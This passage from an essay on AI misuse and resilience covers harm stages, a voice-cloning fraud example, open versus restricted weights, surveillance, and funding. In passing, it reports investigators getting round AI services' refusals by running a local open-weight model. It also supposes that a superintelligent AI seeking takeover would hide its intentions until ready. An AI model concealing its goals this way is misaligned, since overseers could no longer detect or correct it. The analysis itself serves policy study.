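Bernardi and colleagues ask what society can do once people have a capability. They divide the path to harm into five stages: somebody develops an AI system, it spreads to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use causes some initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage.

Restrictions act on the first two stages. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act later "adaptation", and sort them by whether they avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. In one of their examples, pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, without people giving up their cars.

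Under this proposal, society would repeat a cycle of three steps: identify and assess the risks, choose possible responses, then carry them out and measure whether they work. The results would inform the next assessment. Speed matters because AI may change several times in one year, while society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

Bernardi and colleagues illustrate the stages with fraudulent emails, but the stages apply equally well to voice-cloning fraud, in which a criminal uses AI to imitate somebody's voice and asks that person's relative for money.

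| Stage | What happens | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can copy voices | Add an inaudible marker to the recordings it makes |
| Diffusion | The company offers it to the public | Require proof that a voice's owner has agreed; close fraudsters' accounts |
| Use | A fraudster copies a woman's voice and phones her father | Avoid: block calls from faked numbers; prosecute fraudsters |
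| Initial harm | The father believes the call and sends $5,000 | Defend: agree on a family password; delay unusual payments |
| Impact | He can't pay his rent, and the fraudster can afford more calls | Remedy: freeze and return the money; compensate him |

Suppose fraudsters make 10,000 calls a month and 2% succeed, taking $1 million from 200 people. If phone companies and the police halve the number of calls, and passwords and bank warnings halve the success rate, 50 people lose a total of $250,000. If banks then recover 60% of that money, the fraudsters keep $100,000, a tenth of what they made before. Some will probably give up because the work no longer pays.

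Compensation rules affect how hard banks try to prevent fraud. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of an American law that lets cardholders challenge unauthorised charges above $50, which gives card companies a reason to invest in security. A father who makes a transfer himself may not have this protection. In Britain, banks have had to reimburse most victims of such transfers since October 2024, up to £85,000. A refund moves the remaining loss to the bank, which can do more than a frightened parent to prevent further fraud.

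After six months, the banks and the police should check whether fraud has fallen. Surveying people about whether they have lost money would be more informative than counting complaints, because more victims may report fraud once they expect a refund. Fraudsters may have switched to asking for gift cards, which are harder to recover than bank transfers. The next measures might therefore involve shops, where cashiers could ask worried customers whether someone has phoned them.

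If the voice model has open weights, fraudsters can remove the marker and ignore the consent rule, but this doesn't affect the last three stages. Wide access to such a model may therefore be tolerable, even though some people will lose money. The last stage helps far less with an engineered disease.

### Access and control

A person can have access to an AI without any control over it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who favours decentralised AI, raises this objection to plans that would give everyone powerful AI through a company's service. Alexander makes the same point when he compares the owners of open models to independent farmers and the customers of closed ones to serfs.

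In June 2026, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, the American government ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. No government could have cut off access in this way to a model that people had already downloaded.

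Hugging Face also needed a model it controlled. The Atlantic Council reports that when Hugging Face's staff investigated the July attack, the AI services they tried blocked the work, so they ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told ITPro that OpenAI's Daybreak Blue solves this problem. It should help organisations that join before an emergency, but OpenAI still decides who can join.

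Open weights give users independence from a company's rules, though the largest companies keep most of their advantage. Alexander points out that people can use an open model but lack the computers to develop it into a leading one.

Restrictions can also give too much power to whoever enforces them. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of strong restrictions to say where they would stop. Governments might go on to ban open weights, require approval for every new model, or limit where AI researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an American bill from 1995 whose first draft would have made it a crime to post bomb-making instructions online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped with a crime.

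Defenders of restriction can reply that a narrow rule doesn't have to become broader. A limit on one hacking function leaves people free to use the rest of the model, and a government could give the rule an expiry date and let courts hear appeals. The June order shows why such protections matter, since it was about foreigners but also cut off Americans.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

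Alexander opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open, but he is now neutral about open weights. He doubts they can last, because he expects governments to ban them after the first small disaster. He thinks people resist even cheap preparations for a disaster and then overreact when it begins. He would therefore rather not use political influence on a ban that will probably fail now and pass easily later.

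Like Zuckerberg's plan to wait for harmful examples, this works only if the early attacks are small. Alexander argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it 1,000 times as effective, so the first AI-assisted anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one. He also notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody.

A ban can't recall the model the first attacker used. Alexander could answer that a model can stay in circulation if it only doubles the danger, as long as nobody publishes a much more dangerous one. But Toner warns that new techniques could suddenly make released models much better at hacking. An American ban also wouldn't stop developers elsewhere, and Alexander himself says China produces the best open-weight models.

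Alexander acknowledges that AI might improve so fast that no small attack happens first. Going from twice to about 1,000 times as effective takes nine doublings, which is three years if effectiveness doubles every four months and nine months if it doubles every month. If terrorists attempt a biological attack once every five years on average, at random times, the chance of at least one attempt is about 45% in three years but only 14% in nine months. He thinks AI will make attempts more frequent, and that hacking will alarm governments sooner anyway.

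Alexander doesn't apply this reasoning to a superintelligent AI that wants to take over, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. A patient government or a disciplined cult could do the same, so his policy works best against impulsive attackers and ordinary criminals, who are more likely to reveal the danger while it is still small.

### Institutions and surveillance

Zuckerberg compares his balance of power to democratic government, and says that people and institutions with competing interests naturally check one another. But democracies maintain these checks deliberately, by paying judges, holding elections and protecting journalists who embarrass officials. If two people's AI agents accuse each other of an attack, somebody has to establish what happened and have the authority to stop the attacker.

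Zuckerberg could reply that courts and police already exist, and that he wants companies to work closely with them. That reply is reasonable for a crime inside a well-governed country, but less convincing for an attack by a state or as a check on Meta itself. The independent directors who will approve Meta's safety criteria are a useful start, but they sit on the board of a company that Zuckerberg controls.

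Strong defences can also threaten freedom. Buterin discusses a proposal in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that records video and sound all day for a computer to analyse. He objects that the people in charge are often a source of danger themselves. Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes. If 8,000 of the world's eight billion people were planning mass murder, and the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000, it would flag about eight million by mistake, or 1,000 for every real plotter.

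Many defences don't require anyone to watch the public. An air filter works without identifying the people in the room, and a software patch doesn't record what the user types. Companies that screen DNA orders examine a small number of customers who are buying something unusual. Where a defence needs personal data, Buterin recommends cryptographic methods that let people share data, such as a reading from an air tester, while limiting what others can learn about them.

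Restrictions can require surveillance as well. If a dangerous model can run on a laptop, the police can enforce a ban only by finding out what is on people's laptops. A government that wants to avoid this has good reason to fund filters, repairs and screening before dangerous models become that small.

Governments that restrict a technology to stop attackers can deprive the public of a defence. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

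### What governments, companies and foundations are doing

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, is one of the largest donors to have announced money for AI resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says it was finalising more than $130 million in grants in 2026. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. The first two areas are the most closely related to misuse, but Zaremba doesn't say how much each will receive.

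The OpenAI Foundation's larger figures include other causes. In March it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year (Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*), but it says this also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. Its long-term commitment of $25 billion covers both resilience and curing diseases. For comparison, the $130 million is about a quarter of the value of the mRNA vaccine projects that the American health department wound down in 2025.

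Zaremba wants to spend much of the cybersecurity money on important organisations that can't afford good defences. Donations probably help most there, because large companies already have reasons to protect themselves. The Foundation's link to OpenAI may make it less willing to pay for research that would embarrass the company, so resilience work also needs funders with no stake in selling AI.

AI companies mostly contribute access to their models and some money, as in Daybreak, Project Glasswing and Anthropic's $35 million fund for cyber defence. The American government started Gold Eagle to coordinate software repairs, but its most forceful measures in 2026 controlled who could use leading models. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that they have not yet seen concrete federal action, even on measures with broad support, such as transparency and auditing.

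The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current AI resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". It recommends resilience as an extra layer of protection, because technical safeguards may fail and some harms arise in ways developers can't control. It lists DNA screening, plans for responding to cyberattacks and media literacy programmes among the available measures, and says tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage.

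Better measurement would help governments decide what to pay for. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the kind of resilience a society needs, identifying the capacities that should produce it, and choosing indicators that officials can measure. For a cyberattack on hospitals, an indicator might be the share of hospitals that have backups. A surprise drill in which staff restore their records from those backups would be a better test, because a hospital may not know that its backups don't work until it tries to use them.
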